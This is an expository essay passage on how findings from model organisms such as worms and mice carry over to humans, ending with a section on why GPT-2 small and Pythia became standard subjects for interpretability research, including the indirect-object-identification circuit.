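The discovery of *lin-4* attracted little attention at first. Biologists had found it only in *C. elegans* and its close relatives, and it seemed to be an oddity of worm development. In 2000 Ruvkun's group found a second microRNA, *let-7*, which controls the worm's change from larva to adult. They searched the available DNA sequences of flies and humans and found the same 21-nucleotide sequence in both. Later that year they reported finding *let-7* RNA in many kinds of animals, including vertebrates, molluscs and sea squirts, but not in jellyfish, sponges, yeast or plants. In the fly and the zebrafish it appeared late in development, as it does in the worm.

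A match of 21 letters was convincing because it was unlikely to occur by chance. There are 4<sup>21</sup>, or about 4.4 trillion, possible sequences of that length. The human genome has about 3 billion letters on each of two strands, so a match could start in about 6 billion places. If the letters were random, the chance of finding a given 21-letter sequence somewhere in the genome would be about 1 in 700.

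Humans also have a relative of *lin-4*, called miR-125, but the two are identical only in their first 11 letters. A given sequence of 11 letters should occur by chance about 1,400 times in the human genome, so biologists could hardly have found miR-125 by searching the whole genome for *lin-4* alone. They recognized it after 2001, when several laboratories began collecting microRNAs directly from cells and found dozens in worms, flies and humans.

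The *lin-4* finding was not peculiar to worms. In Ankeny and Leonelli's terms, it had a very wide scope from the beginning, but biologists learned this only seven years later, through a second gene. Anyone judging the worm in 1999 by how well its findings carried over to other species would have counted *lin-4* as a failure, although Ambros and Ruvkun received a Nobel Prize for the *lin-4* work in 2024.

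RNA interference, which uses some of the same machinery, carried over less directly. Researchers had noticed in petunias and in the mould *Neurospora* that adding an extra copy of a gene could silence the original, but they could not explain why. In 1998 Andrew Fire, Craig Mello and their colleagues showed in worms that double-stranded RNA silences a matching gene far more effectively than either strand alone. The method seemed not to work in most mammalian cells, because long double-stranded RNA triggers an antiviral response that shuts down protein production generally. In 2001 Thomas Tuschl's group avoided this response by using pieces only 21 letters long. Budding yeast, one of the most heavily studied organisms in biology, has lost RNA interference, so nobody could have discovered it there.

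### Genes that flies and worms lost

When the worm and fly genomes were finished, in 1998 and 2000, biologists could ask which human genes were new. If a human gene had no counterpart in the fly, the worm or yeast, it seemed to have appeared in vertebrates after their ancestors separated from those of the other animals.

The first analysis of the human genome, in 2001, listed 223 human proteins that resembled bacterial ones but had no match in the fly, the worm, yeast or *Arabidopsis*, and proposed that vertebrates had acquired many of the genes directly from bacteria. Steven Salzberg and his colleagues repeated the search with more species that same year and cut the list to about 40. They argued that the remaining genes were probably also old ones that the comparison species had lost. In the first analysis, an old gene missing from just those four species would have looked like one acquired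 from bacteria.

Corals gave a clearer test because their ancestors separated from ours before those of flies and worms did. In 2003 biologists in Australia sequenced a sample of active genes from the coral *Acropora millepora*. Of those that closely matched genes in other animals, more than 10% had a clear counterpart in humans but none in flies or worms. The common ancestor of all these animals must therefore have had the genes, and the ancestors of flies and worms lost them.

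The mistake was easier to make because flies and nematodes gave matching results. Both belong to the same large group of moulting animals, despite seeming very different, so a single loss in their common ancestor could explain why both lack a gene. Both lineages have also changed quickly. Most of the coral sequences resembled human genes more closely than those of flies or nematodes. Choosing one standard animal from a different branch, such as a coral or a marine worm, would have prevented many of these errors, while adding another insect would have helped much less.

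### Larger samples than the famous cases

These examples can't show how often findings carry over, because they are all famous. Textbooks cover Hox genes and cell death because those findings turned out to apply widely, and a result that held only in worms would seldom have interested biologists who studied other animals. Failures are also hard to publish. If a biologist looks for a worm gene in snails and finds nothing, the gene may be absent or the search may have been poor, as a search for *lin-4* would have been. Biologists noticed that beetles lack *bicoid* partly because the gene was already famous.

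Comparisons that start from a long list of genes are less open to this bias. *Developmental genetics with model organisms* reports that about 61% of human disease genes have functional counterparts in the fly. But losing a counterpart doesn't necessarily have the same effect. The University of Michigan's *Mouse can do without man's most treasured genes* describes a comparison of 120 genes that people need to survive and reproduce. Mice could do without about 26 of them (22%), far more than the researchers had expected.

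Those 26 may partly reflect the choice of strain. Mice of the 129 strain usually die young if they lack the enzyme caspase-3, a relative of the worm's *ced-3*, but C57BL/6 mice without it can live to adulthood. Whether a mouse gene is listed as essential can therefore depend on the strain used.

### Do mice respond to injury as people do?

The best-known dispute about whether results carry over from mice concerns severe inflammation, which can spread through the body after a bad burn, a major injury or an infection. *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (Seok, Warren and colleagues, 2013) reported that nearly 150 clinical trials of drugs meant to block this reaction in critically ill patients had all failed.

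One study measured gene activity in white blood cells from 167 patients with major injuries, 244 with burns, and 4 healthy volunteers given a small dose of endotoxin, a bacterial poison. It compared these people with C57BL/6 mice that had similar injuries or received endotoxin, using 16 treated mice and 16 controls for each condition.

They began with about 5,500 genes whose activity at least doubled or halved in people, and kept the 4,918 that had a counterpart in the mouse data. They took each gene's largest change at any time and compared these changes between conditions, mainly using *R*<sup>2</sup>, the square of the ordinary correlation, which is 0 if there is no linear relationship and 1 if the relationship is perfectly linear.

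| Conditions compared | *R*<sup>2</sup> | Genes that changed in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Human injuries and human burns | 0.91 | 97% |
| Human endotoxin and human injuries or burns | 0.47 | 88% |
| Human and mouse conditions | 0.00–0.09 | 47–63% |
| Mouse conditions with each other | 0.00–0.13 | 39–63% |

Chance alone would make about 50% of genes change in the same direction, so the mice seemed to reveal almost nothing about the patients.

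*Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (Takao and Miyakawa, 2015) reanalysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion. It used only genes that had changed significantly in both species, and found that 77–93% of these changed in the same direction. The correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.68. *Concordant and discordant gene expression patterns in mouse strains* (Domaszewska, Scheuermann and colleagues, 2017) points out that the first analysis gave 0.08 for burns and the second gave 0.68.

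Part of that gap comes from how the figures were reported. The 0.08 is a squared correlation, while the 0.68 is unsquared and would be 0.46 if squared. Takao and Miyakawa also used Spearman's correlation, which compares the ranking of the changes instead of their size. This probably made little difference, because when Seok and colleagues tried rankings, they got results similar to their original ones.

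Most of the gap comes from the choice of genes, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 1,000 genes change in patients. In mice, 200 of them respond, and 85% of those change in the same direction as in people. The other 800 don't respond, so their measured changes are noise and match the human direction half the time. If each change is counted only as up or down, and half go each way in both species, the correlation is the share of genes that agree minus the share that disagree.

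| Genes included | Same direction | Correlation | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 that changed in people | 57% | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| The 200 that also changed in mice | 85% | 0.70 | 0.49 |

The same hypothetical mouse data can give results close to those of both papers, because the papers asked different questions. Seok and colleagues asked how much of the human response appears in mice, and found very little. Takao and Miyakawa asked whether genes that respond in both species change in the same direction, and found that most do. Selecting only those genes can't by itself have produced the agreement, since unrelated responses would match only about half the time. But it excluded every gene that responds in people and not in mice, which is the kind of failure that matters most to someone choosing a drug target.

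Takao and Miyakawa defended the selection by arguing that the earlier methods could detect little and that people who work with animal models rarely use those methods. *Pick one* (2014), a post on the neurologist Ulrich Dirnagl's blog, summarizes their argument: including genes that responded only in humans had severely biased the original result. That argument seems wrong if the question is how well mice reproduce a human disease, because those genes are part of the disease. Seok and colleagues had also anticipated some of the criticism. When they started from genes that responded in mice, the mouse correlations were still no higher than 0.22.

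Other criticisms of the first paper are harder to dismiss. In *Concerns over interspecies transcriptional comparisons in mice and humans after trauma*, Osterburg, Hexley and colleagues (2013) objected that it used a single inbred mouse strain and compared up to a year of patient data with a week of mouse data. Gene expression returned to normal within hours or days in mice but often took months in humans, so a late human peak could have no counterpart in the mouse data.

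Human and mouse blood contain different mixtures of cells. Neutrophils, which attack bacteria, make up 50–70% of white blood cells in humans but only 10–25% in mice, according to Domaszewska and colleagues. Suppose an injury raises their share from 60% to 90% in a patient and from 20% to 60% in a mouse. A gene active only in neutrophils would then appear to become 1.5 times as active in the patient and 3 times as active in the mouse, even if its activity in each neutrophil stayed the same.

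In *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research*, Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues (2016) tried to avoid choosing genes by a cutoff. They ranked all the genes by how much they changed and tested whether the genes of each known inflammatory pathway gathered near the top or bottom of the list. They then compared the pathways that responded in 8 human and 9 mouse studies. The overlap was greater than chance in 96% of comparisons between human studies, 57% of those between human and mouse studies, and 47% of those between mouse studies.

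The mouse studies differed greatly. Injecting mice with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, or puncturing the gut so that its bacteria leaked out, produced a response much like that of most patients. The response to endotoxin given by mouth did not resemble the patients' response. Takao and Miyakawa's method is little help in choosing a mouse model, because 121 of 137 comparisons came out as significant when Weidner and colleagues applied it to the wider set of studies. But Weidner and colleagues identified the best models from the same data they used to rate them, so some may have done well by luck. Confirming the ranking would take new patients and new mice.

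Domaszewska and colleagues looked for genes that change in the same direction in humans and mice, and for genes that change in opposite directions. They scored each gene by multiplying its change in humans by its change in mice, giving more weight to changes that were unlikely to be due to chance. The score is positive if the gene goes up in both species or down in both, and negative if it goes up in one and down in the other. In the first day after a burn, 68 groups of related genes changed in the same direction in both species, and only 2 changed in opposite directions. A week later, many groups connected with T cells and B cells were still responding in people but no longer in mice, and genes that respond to interferon, a signal of viral infection, were changing in opposite directions. Mice may therefore be a reasonable model for the first day of a patient's illness but a poor one for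 the second week.

The study examined tuberculosis, for which neither of the earlier methods worked well. The first found no significant correlation between mice and patients. The second discarded nearly all gene pairs, keeping 316 of 15,004 in one comparison. The strain of mouse also mattered. C57BL/6 mice survive the infection for 200 to 300 days, while 129S2 mice die within 40 days but develop lung damage that looks more like the human disease.

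*Inflammatory findings on species extrapolations*, a 2013 commentary, drew a much wider conclusion from the original result, arguing that there was no reason to expect mice to do better in any other field. But inflammation may be an especially hard case. Microbes put strong and varied pressure on the immune system of every species, and Seok and colleagues themselves note that mice tolerate inflammation extraordinarily well. Killing most mice takes 5 to 25 milligrams of endotoxin per kilogram of body weight, at least 160,000 times the 30 billionths of a gram per kilogram that has reportedly sent a person into shock. The two species differ far less in how their cells read the genetic code or cut introns out of RNA.

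### Regulators and funders turn away from animals

In the United States, doubts about animal tests have begun to affect official policy. A law passed in December 2022 made clear that drug companies may use other methods, such as human cells or computer models, to support an application to test a drug in people. In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs, published a plan to make animal studies the exception in safety testing within three to five years, starting with tests of monoclonal antibodies, which are proteins designed to bind to one target. Later that month NIH announced an office to develop and promote research methods based on human biology, and in July it said it would no longer invite grant applications exclusively for work on animals.

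An antibody that fits a human protein precisely may act differently on an animal's version of that protein or on the animal's cells. In 2006 six volunteers in London became critically ill after receiving the antibody TGN1412 at a dose 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated. The human immune cells that reacted most strongly carry the antibody's target, which the corresponding cells in those monkeys lack.

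The FDA also argued that more than 90% of drugs that seem safe and effective in animals never win approval. This figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some of those drugs failed for commercial reasons or worked no better than existing ones. It also leaves out drugs that companies abandoned after animal tests showed harm. Those drugs rarely reach human trials, so nobody knows how many would have harmed people.

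## Experiments that vary the standardization of mice

A result from mice may fail to hold in people because the species differ or because laboratories keep mice in uniform conditions. Researchers can test whether those conditions matter by changing them and repeating the experiment. Most who have done so kept using inbred strains and varied where or how the mice lived, so their results are better evidence about the effects of uniform surroundings than about those of uniform genes.

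### One protocol in three laboratories

Laboratories often reported different behavior in the same strain of mouse, but they also used different equipment and procedures. Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek (1999), in *Genetics of Mouse Behavior*, removed as many of these differences as they could. In Albany, Edmonton and Portland, Oregon, they tested six inbred strains, a cross between two strains, and a "knockout" strain that lacked one receptor for the brain chemical serotonin. Each laboratory tested 128 mice, 16 of each of the eight kinds. All three used the same equipment, food, bedding and cage-cleaning schedule, and began within the same half hour, local time, on 20 April 1998.

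The table shows how much of the variation in four measures each factor would explain if it were the only one in the experiment. The last column shows whether the differences between strains changed from one laboratory to another.

| Measure | Strain | Laboratory | Strain differences that depended on the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled in an open arena | 60% | 16% | 6% |
| Entries into the arms of a raised maze | 39% | 33% | 21% |
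| Time in the maze's exposed arms, a sign of low anxiety | 8% | 21% | 7% |
| Alcohol drunk | 48% | none detected | none detected |

The last column is more worrying because it shows that the differences between strains changed from city to city. If every strain were more active in Edmonton by the same amount, comparisons between strains would be unaffected. In the raised maze, knockout mice were more active than unaltered mice in Portland, about equally active in Edmonton and, if anything, less active in Albany. A geneticist working in only one of these cities could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the effect of the missing receptor.

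Crabbe and colleagues could not identify the cause. Tap water, humidity and the layout of the rooms still differed, and the experimenter in Edmonton wore a respirator because of a severe allergy to mice. Even the results for alcohol drinking, which were consistent across the three sites, did not match earlier work. Researchers had found that the knockout mice drank much more than unaltered ones, and had replicated this four times, but none of the three laboratories saw this difference in 1998.

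Large differences between strains held up much better. MacKay and Anholt (2007) describe a later comparison by Wahlsten and his colleagues, in which strain differences persisted across laboratories and decades. *IntelliCage* describes a study of 288 mice in automated cages in Stockholm, Hamburg, Zürich and Rome. The mice were more active in some cities than others, but the strains ranked in the same order everywhere. Automated cages and the 1998 alcohol test both involved little handling, so contact with experimenters may be one source of the disagreements.

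### The standardization fallacy

In 2000 the biologist Hanno Würbel used the term "standardization fallacy" for the expectation, shared by many biologists, that more uniform mice would make results easier to reproduce in other laboratories. Uniform mice and housing reduce the noise within one laboratory's experiment, but some differences between laboratories always remain. If a drug's effect depends on those differences, a strictly standardized experiment gives a precise result that may hold only in the laboratory where it was done.

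Suppose that a drug raises mice's scores on some test by 10 points, averaged over all laboratories, but that its true effect varies between laboratories with a standard deviation, τ, of 6 points. Mice that get the same treatment in the same laboratory vary with a standard deviation, σ, of 5. If researchers divide *n* treated mice and *n* untreated ones equally among *k* laboratories, the standard error of their estimate is

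√(τ²/*k* + 2σ²/*n*)

Researchers in a single laboratory can measure only the second term, which comes from differences between mice. The last column below shows how often a 95% confidence interval based on that term alone would contain the true average of 10.

| Design | Error from differences between mice | Total error | Intervals containing the true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory, 24 mice | 2.0 | 6.3 | about 50% |
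| One laboratory, 24 mice that vary half as much | 1.0 | 6.1 | about 27% |
| One laboratory, 48 mice | 1.4 | 6.2 | about 36% |
| Four laboratories, 24 mice in total | 2.0 | 3.6 | about 76% |

Making the mice twice as uniform barely improves the estimate but halves the width of the interval, so researchers become more confident in an answer that is nearly as wrong as before. Adding mice has a similar effect. Using four laboratories improves the estimate much more, and researchers can compare the four to see how much the effect varies and widen their interval to match.

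The argument depends on how large τ is. If the drug worked equally well everywhere, τ would be zero, and making the mice twice as uniform would halve the total error.

### Varying conditions on purpose

Few researchers can run every experiment in four laboratories. Würbel proposed imitating the differences between laboratories within a single laboratory by deliberately using mice of different ages or housing them differently.

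He, his student Helene Richter and the animal scientist Joseph Garner first tried the idea on existing data from 432 mice (*Are lab standards harmful*, The Scientist). According to Purdue University's *Mice and men should have more in common in clinical trials* (2009), the data compared three strains in three laboratories, in two types of cage and at three times, which made 18 versions of the same experiment. When the researchers analysed these versions separately, they found nearly ten times as many false differences between strains as expected by chance. When they instead formed groups by taking a mouse of each strain from each environment, the excess disappeared.

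This was weak evidence for Würbel's proposal. Every mixed group drew on the same set of environments, including other laboratories, so one would expect the groups to agree with each other. Crabbe told Laursen (2009), in *Experimental design could reduce need for animal tests*, that the researchers needed to show the benefit experimentally.

In *Systematic variation improves reproducibility of animal experiments*, Richter, Garner and Auer (2010) compared uniform and varied designs across four replicate experiments and found that varying just two factors made the results almost perfectly reproducible. Other biologists who reanalysed the data in 2013 disagreed, because the original analysis had treated 36 measures of behaviour as independent, although many were closely related. For example, a mouse exploring the edge of an arena can't also be exploring the centre. After grouping related measures,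 the critics found no detectable benefit from varying the factors.

A larger test, reported in *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* (Richter, Garner and colleagues, 2011), also gave disappointing results. It used 384 female mice in six laboratories, with 32 C57BL/6 and 32 DBA/2 mice in each. In the uniform design, all the mice were 12 weeks old and had nesting material. In the varied design, half were 8 weeks old and half were 16, and their cages contained either a shelter or climbing structures.

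Across 29 measures of behaviour, the differences between strains varied slightly less from laboratory to laboratory in the varied design (*p* = 0.049). This improvement was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for the position of the cages (*p* = 0.076). Many of the measures overlap, so even the small improvement is less certain than it appears from the *p*-values. Results still differed seriously between laboratories under both designs. In Giessen, DBA/2 mice spent much longer than C57BL/6 mice exploring a new object, but in the varied design in Zürich they spent less time.

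Richter and colleagues suspected that age and cage furniture did not change the mice enough to imitate the differences between laboratories. They may be right, but the method is then hard to use in practice, because a researcher has to know in advance which conditions matter. In 2024, researchers who used mice from different breeding sites found no improvement either. Researchers can also divide a study into several small experiments on different dates and let conditions change naturally between them. *Improving reproducibility in animal research by splitting the study population* reports that this can help.

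### Using more than one laboratory

In *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples* (2018), Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues estimated how much researchers would gain by using several laboratories. They based simulations on 440 published animal studies of 13 treatments for stroke, heart attack and breast cancer. In 50 of these studies, researchers had cooled rodents after a stroke, which reduced the volume of damaged brain tissue by an average of 48%. Voelkl and colleagues treated this average as the true effect. They then simulated experiments on 24 animals, drawing the results from one study or dividing the animals among several, and repeated this 100,000 times.

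| Laboratories | 95% intervals containing the true effect | Experiments that missed the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% |
| 3 | 83% | 13% |
| 4 | 87% | 13% |

Adding a second laboratory produced most of the improvement and required no extra animals. Using more laboratories also made the intervals more reliable for the other 12 treatments. But with only 12 animals in total, the share of simulated cooling experiments that missed the effect rose from 30% with one laboratory to 36% with three.

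The simulations probably exaggerate what a planned study would gain. *Reproducible preclinical research*, a commentary on the work, points out that the original studies used different strains, ages and housing. Laboratories working together would normally agree on a protocol, so their results should differ less. The "true" effect was also the average of the same studies that supplied the simulated results, and a mixture of several studies tends to be closer to that average than a single study is.

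Using a shared protocol can by itself make results more consistent between laboratories. *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* (2025) cites a study of drugs in mice in which doing so substantially reduced the variation. In the insect study itself, the effects of treatments on sawflies and flour beetles still depended on the laboratory despite a shared protocol.

Some newer projects standardize some conditions and let others vary. *Assessing the effects of fluids and antibiotics in an acute murine model* (2026) describes a planned sepsis experiment in which multiple laboratories will get mice from the same source and follow the same procedures. They will use both sexes and will not try to remove differences between buildings or staff. *Strengthening translational preclinical research through confirmatory multi-laboratory studies* (2026) recommends writing protocols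 centrally but advises against making everything uniform.

### Mice that meet ordinary microbes

Laboratories usually protect mice from infection with filtered air and sterilized food and bedding. This makes results easier to compare, but it also means the mice have had far fewer infections than most mammals. The dispute over whether mice respond to injury as people do mostly concerned one strain, and it could not show how much this lack of exposure might explain any mismatch.

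In *Normalizing the environment recapitulates adult human immune traits in laboratory mice* (2016), Beura and colleagues tested how exposure to microbes affects the immune system by housing laboratory mice with pet-store mice, which carry many infections. They looked at T cells, including the CD8 T cells that kill infected cells. *Leveraging mice with diverse microbial exposures for advances in osteoimmunology* gives their figures for CD8 T cells in the blood. In clean laboratory mice, about 70% of these cells were naive, meaning they had never responded to an infection, compared with 19% in pet-store mice. Cells that had responded to an infection made up about 5% in the clean mice and 47% in the pet-store mice.

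Clean laboratory mice had immune systems like those of newborn humans, while pet-store mice had immune systems more like those of adults. After the laboratory mice lived with pet-store mice, their immune systems became more like those of adult humans, and their resistance to infection changed. Their genes were the same as before, so the cause had to be their surroundings.

Rosshart, Herz and colleagues (2019), in *Laboratory mice born to wild mice have natural microbiota*, gave laboratory mice the microbes of wild mice by transferring C57BL/6 embryos into wild females. The offspring, which they called wildlings, had standard genes but acquired their mothers' bacteria, fungi and viruses. These microbes persisted for several generations and recovered after antibiotic treatment.

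They then gave the wildlings two kinds of drug that had done well in rodents and failed in people:

- **An antibody that activates T cells through a receptor called CD28.** TGN1412, the antibody that harmed the London volunteers, was of this kind. In ordinary laboratory mice, the antibody increased the number of T cells that restrain inflammation. In wildlings it did not, and it caused an inflammatory reaction like the one in people.
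- **Drugs that block TNF, a protein that promotes inflammation.** They saved ordinary mice from a lethal dose of endotoxin but did not save wildlings. Similar drugs had failed in patients with septic shock.

These results are impressive because the mice differed in their microbes but not in their strain. But Rosshart and colleagues chose both drugs because they had already failed in people. A mouse in which every drug failed would have matched the human result for the TNF blockers, though not the specific reaction to the antibody. To learn whether wildlings generally predict human responses, researchers would also need to test drugs that work in people, preferably before the human results are known.

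Recent work suggests that contact with microbes affects some experimental results but not others. In *Diverse infection models demonstrate robust resistance of Mycobacterium tuberculosis to innate immunity* (2026), researchers housed C57BL/6 mice with pet-shop mice for 60 days. The C57BL/6 mice gained memory T cells, but this did not change how well they controlled tuberculosis.

Natural microbes are also hard to standardize. *Embracing the heterogeneity of natural viruses in mouse studies* describes hundreds of laboratory mice that lived with animals from three pet stores. Over three years, these mice acquired 153 combinations of pathogens. No particular combination explained the change in their T cells, so the change seems robust. However, another laboratory could not easily recreate the same mice.

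*Soil-derived microbiota induces T regulatory cells* (2026) raises a similar objection to several such methods, including the embryo transfers needed for wildlings, and proposes a cheaper one based on soil. *Laboratory mice engrafted with natural gut microbiota possess a wildling-like phenotype* (2025) describes transplanting gut microbes from wildlings into ordinary laboratory mice, and recommends microbes from wild mice as a new standard. If laboratories adopt such a standard, their mice will still be uniform but will carry microbes more like those of wild animals.

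### Which design suits which question

*Reducing versus Embracing Variation as Strategies for Reproducibility* gives the traditional reasons for standardization: it removes distracting influences, reduces the number of animals and makes results from different institutes easier to compare. The number of animals needed depends on how much they vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need about 16σ²/*d*² animals in each group, where σ is the standard deviation within a group. If *d* and σ are both 5 points, they need about 16 mice per group. If the mice vary twice as much, so that σ is 10, they need about 64.

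Researchers can vary conditions without losing all of this advantage. If they include both treated and untreated mice at each age and in each type of housing, they can compare mice of the same age and housing. Any effect of age that changes the scores of both groups equally then cancels out. This leaves variation in the treatment's effect, which researchers need to know about to generalize their results.

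Strict uniformity makes most sense for finding out whether something can have an effect, or how it works. In Snell's research on grafts, for example, it mattered little whether mice elsewhere would have rejected a graft a day sooner. Geneticists who study behaviour have more reason to be careful, because the effects of single genes are often small. Crabbe and colleagues advise them to replicate a small effect in their own laboratory first, and then in others if possible.

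A company deciding whether to test a drug in people needs to know how large the drug's effect is and how much it varies with circumstances. Voelkl and colleagues recommend using several laboratories to measure this, as long as the study has enough animals to give a single laboratory at least an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the drug acts on the immune system, the company would also have good reason to test it in mice with natural microbes, although nobody yet knows how often results from those mice would lead it to reject a drug that works.

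## How GPT-2 small and Pythia became interpretability's usual subjects

Interpretability researchers usually study GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 for purposes other than interpretability, and Pythia, which the non-profit group EleutherAI built for research in 2023.

### Inside a language model

A language model predicts how a text will continue. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It then transforms these lists using its weights, which are millions or billions of fixed numbers, to produce a probability for every token that could come next. To train the model, developers start with random weights, run the model on large amounts of text, and use an algorithm to repeatedly adjust the weights so that the tokens that actually came next become more probable. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model,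 but the weights don't come with an explanation of how the model works.

The calculation takes place in a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. For each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and to every earlier one, and copies information mainly from those with the most weight. Researchers say that the head "attends" to those tokens.

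Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe each token's list of numbers as a shared state, to which every part of a layer adds its output:

state after the layer = state before it + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward network

Because the outputs of attention heads add up, researchers can estimate how much each head contributed to a prediction. They can also replace one head's output and see how the prediction changes.

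A circuit is a set of connected components inside the network that together carry out one task. To find one, researchers must work out which heads and feed-forward networks matter for the task, and what each passes to the others.

### A small model, released out of caution

OpenAI introduced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It trained the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, on 8 million web pages. OpenAI worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it first released only GPT-2 small, a much smaller version that it considered the least dangerous, for researchers to experiment with. It released the next size up in May and the full model in November.

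OpenAI imagined researchers using the GPT-2 models to understand their behaviours, capabilities and biases, according to a statement quoted by Hugging Face, which hosts GPT-2. But OpenAI did not release all the training data or any copies of the model from earlier in its training, both of which would have helped people find out how it came to work as it does.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in all. OpenAI first reported 117 million parameters but later said this count was wrong, and the usual figure is now 124 million. About 39 million of these parameters only convert tokens into numbers.

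The number of possible connections between components grows much faster than the number of components. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) gives figures for three models, excluding the parameters that convert tokens. GPT-2 small's 158 components are its 144 attention heads, 12 feed-forward networks, input, and output.

| Model | Parameters | Components | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 85 million | 158 | 32,491 |
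| GPT-2 large | 708 million | 758 | 810,703 |
| Llama-2 | 6.5 billion | 1,058 | 1,592,881 |

Llama-2 has less than seven times as many components as GPT-2 small but 49 times as many connections that might belong to a circuit. Larger models also need more expensive computers. According to the online *Model Selection Guide*, GPT-2 small needs about 1 gigabyte of memory and can run without a graphics processor, though slowly. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters needs about 28 gigabytes.

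### One sentence through a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains much of how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so the paper calls the task indirect object identification (IOI). The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

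A simple rule solves the task: find all the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Three main groups of attention heads carry it out:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John". They add a signal that this name has already appeared, and where.
2. At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads pick up that signal from the second "John". (S stands for the subject of the sentence, John.) They alter the input to the next group of heads so that those heads attend less to "John".
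3. Also at "to", name mover heads attend to the earlier names. With "John" suppressed, they attend mostly to "Mary", and copy that name to the output.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. They ran the model on sentences like this one, and on versions with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", which have no single right answer. They then replaced one head's output in the first run with its output from the second. If Mary's score fell relative to John's, the head mattered to the model's answer.

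They measured this lead as the difference between the model's raw scores for the two names, which equals the natural log of the ratio of their probabilities. The average lead was 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about *e*<sup>3.56</sup>, or 35, times as probable as "John".

Once Wang and colleagues had found the heads that affect the output directly, they looked for the heads that affect those, and so on. They also tested separately whether each group of heads did what they thought it did. For example, the name movers should copy any name, not just Mary's. In a simulation of full attention to a name, the name movers put that name among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

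The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, some with surprising roles. A few heads lower the score of the correct name, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Others contribute little until an experimenter disables the name movers, and then perform the same function. The circuit explains almost nothing about the feed-forward networks, although the model can't do the task if all of them after the first layer are disabled. It also failed the hardest of Wang and colleagues' tests.

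Nearly four years later, *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) repeated several of these experiments with new software. The same three name movers had the strongest effects, but disabling all three slightly raised the correct name's average lead, from 3.48 to 3.52, probably because the backup heads took over. The original description of what the heads do has held up well, but it is harder to say which of them are necessary.

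### How each result made the next one cheaper

GPT-2 small became popular partly because it was small and its weights were free. By 2022 the GPT-Neo and OPT families also included free models with about 125 million parameters, but researchers had begun to build tools, lessons and published results around GPT-2 small, and each of these gave the next researcher a reason to choose it.

The code for the IOI study was in Easy-Transformer, a library that became TransformerLens. Neel Nanda wrote it after leaving the AI company Anthropic, because he was frustrated by the lack of free tools for examining a model's internals. It lets researchers save, change or remove any of the numbers a model computes along the way with a few lines of code. The library soon supported more than 40 models, but its *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* used GPT-2 small as the example. Until 2026, adding a new type of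 model meant rewriting it in the library's own format, according to the TransformerLens user guide. This gave researchers a reason to use models that someone had already converted.

Courses then taught the same model and the same circuit. In ARENA, a popular set of tutorials, students write GPT-2 from scratch and later replicate the IOI study. Bau Lab's course notes, *Circuit Discovery*, also use the study to teach how to find circuits. Teachers had few other circuits to choose from. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda called the IOI circuit "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model".

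Ready-made sparse autoencoders also drew researchers to these models. A single number inside a model often responds to several unrelated subjects, which makes it hard to interpret. Researchers think this happens because models represent more features of a text than they have numbers to store them in. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these features. In GPT-2 small, it might turn the 768 numbers that represent a token into more than 20,000, all but a few dozen of them zero, and then reconstruct the original 768 from those few dozen. Researchers train it to keep both the reconstruction error and the total activity of the features small. If this works, each feature responds to something recognizable, such as mentions of California.

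Training an autoencoder takes time and computing power, and each layer normally needs its own. Once someone had published a set for GPT-2 small, other researchers could download it and go straight to studying the features. The *Model Selection Guide* recommended GPT-2 small for this research on the grounds that it had the most complete autoencoder coverage of any model in 2025.

Known circuits also gave researchers a way to test new methods. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes training cross-layer transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that follow features from one layer to another, on GPT-2 small. The company tested them on the "greater-than" task, in which the model has to complete a range of years with a later year, because other researchers had already described that circuit. When a new method fails to find a circuit, researchers can tell more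 easily in GPT-2 small than in an unfamiliar model whether the method is poor or the circuit doesn't exist.

Well-known circuits are less useful for testing AI systems that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a response in which GPT-5 describes the IOI circuit, including its name movers and S-inhibition heads, but credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. An AI system that reports the right heads may therefore have memorized them from its training data instead of finding them. Testing whether it can find a circuit requires an unpublished one, so researchers must give up much of what made GPT-2 small convenient.

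### Pythia, built for experiments on training

GPT-2 small is a finished model, so studying it reveals little about how its circuits formed. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) wanted to study how models change during training and as they get larger. They found no existing set of models that met their requirements, so they trained their own, Pythia.

| | GPT-2 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes | 4, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters | 8, from 70 million to 12 billion |
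| Checkpoints released for each model | 1 | 154 |
| Training data | Not released in full | Public |
| Order of the training data | Unknown | Known, and the same for every size |

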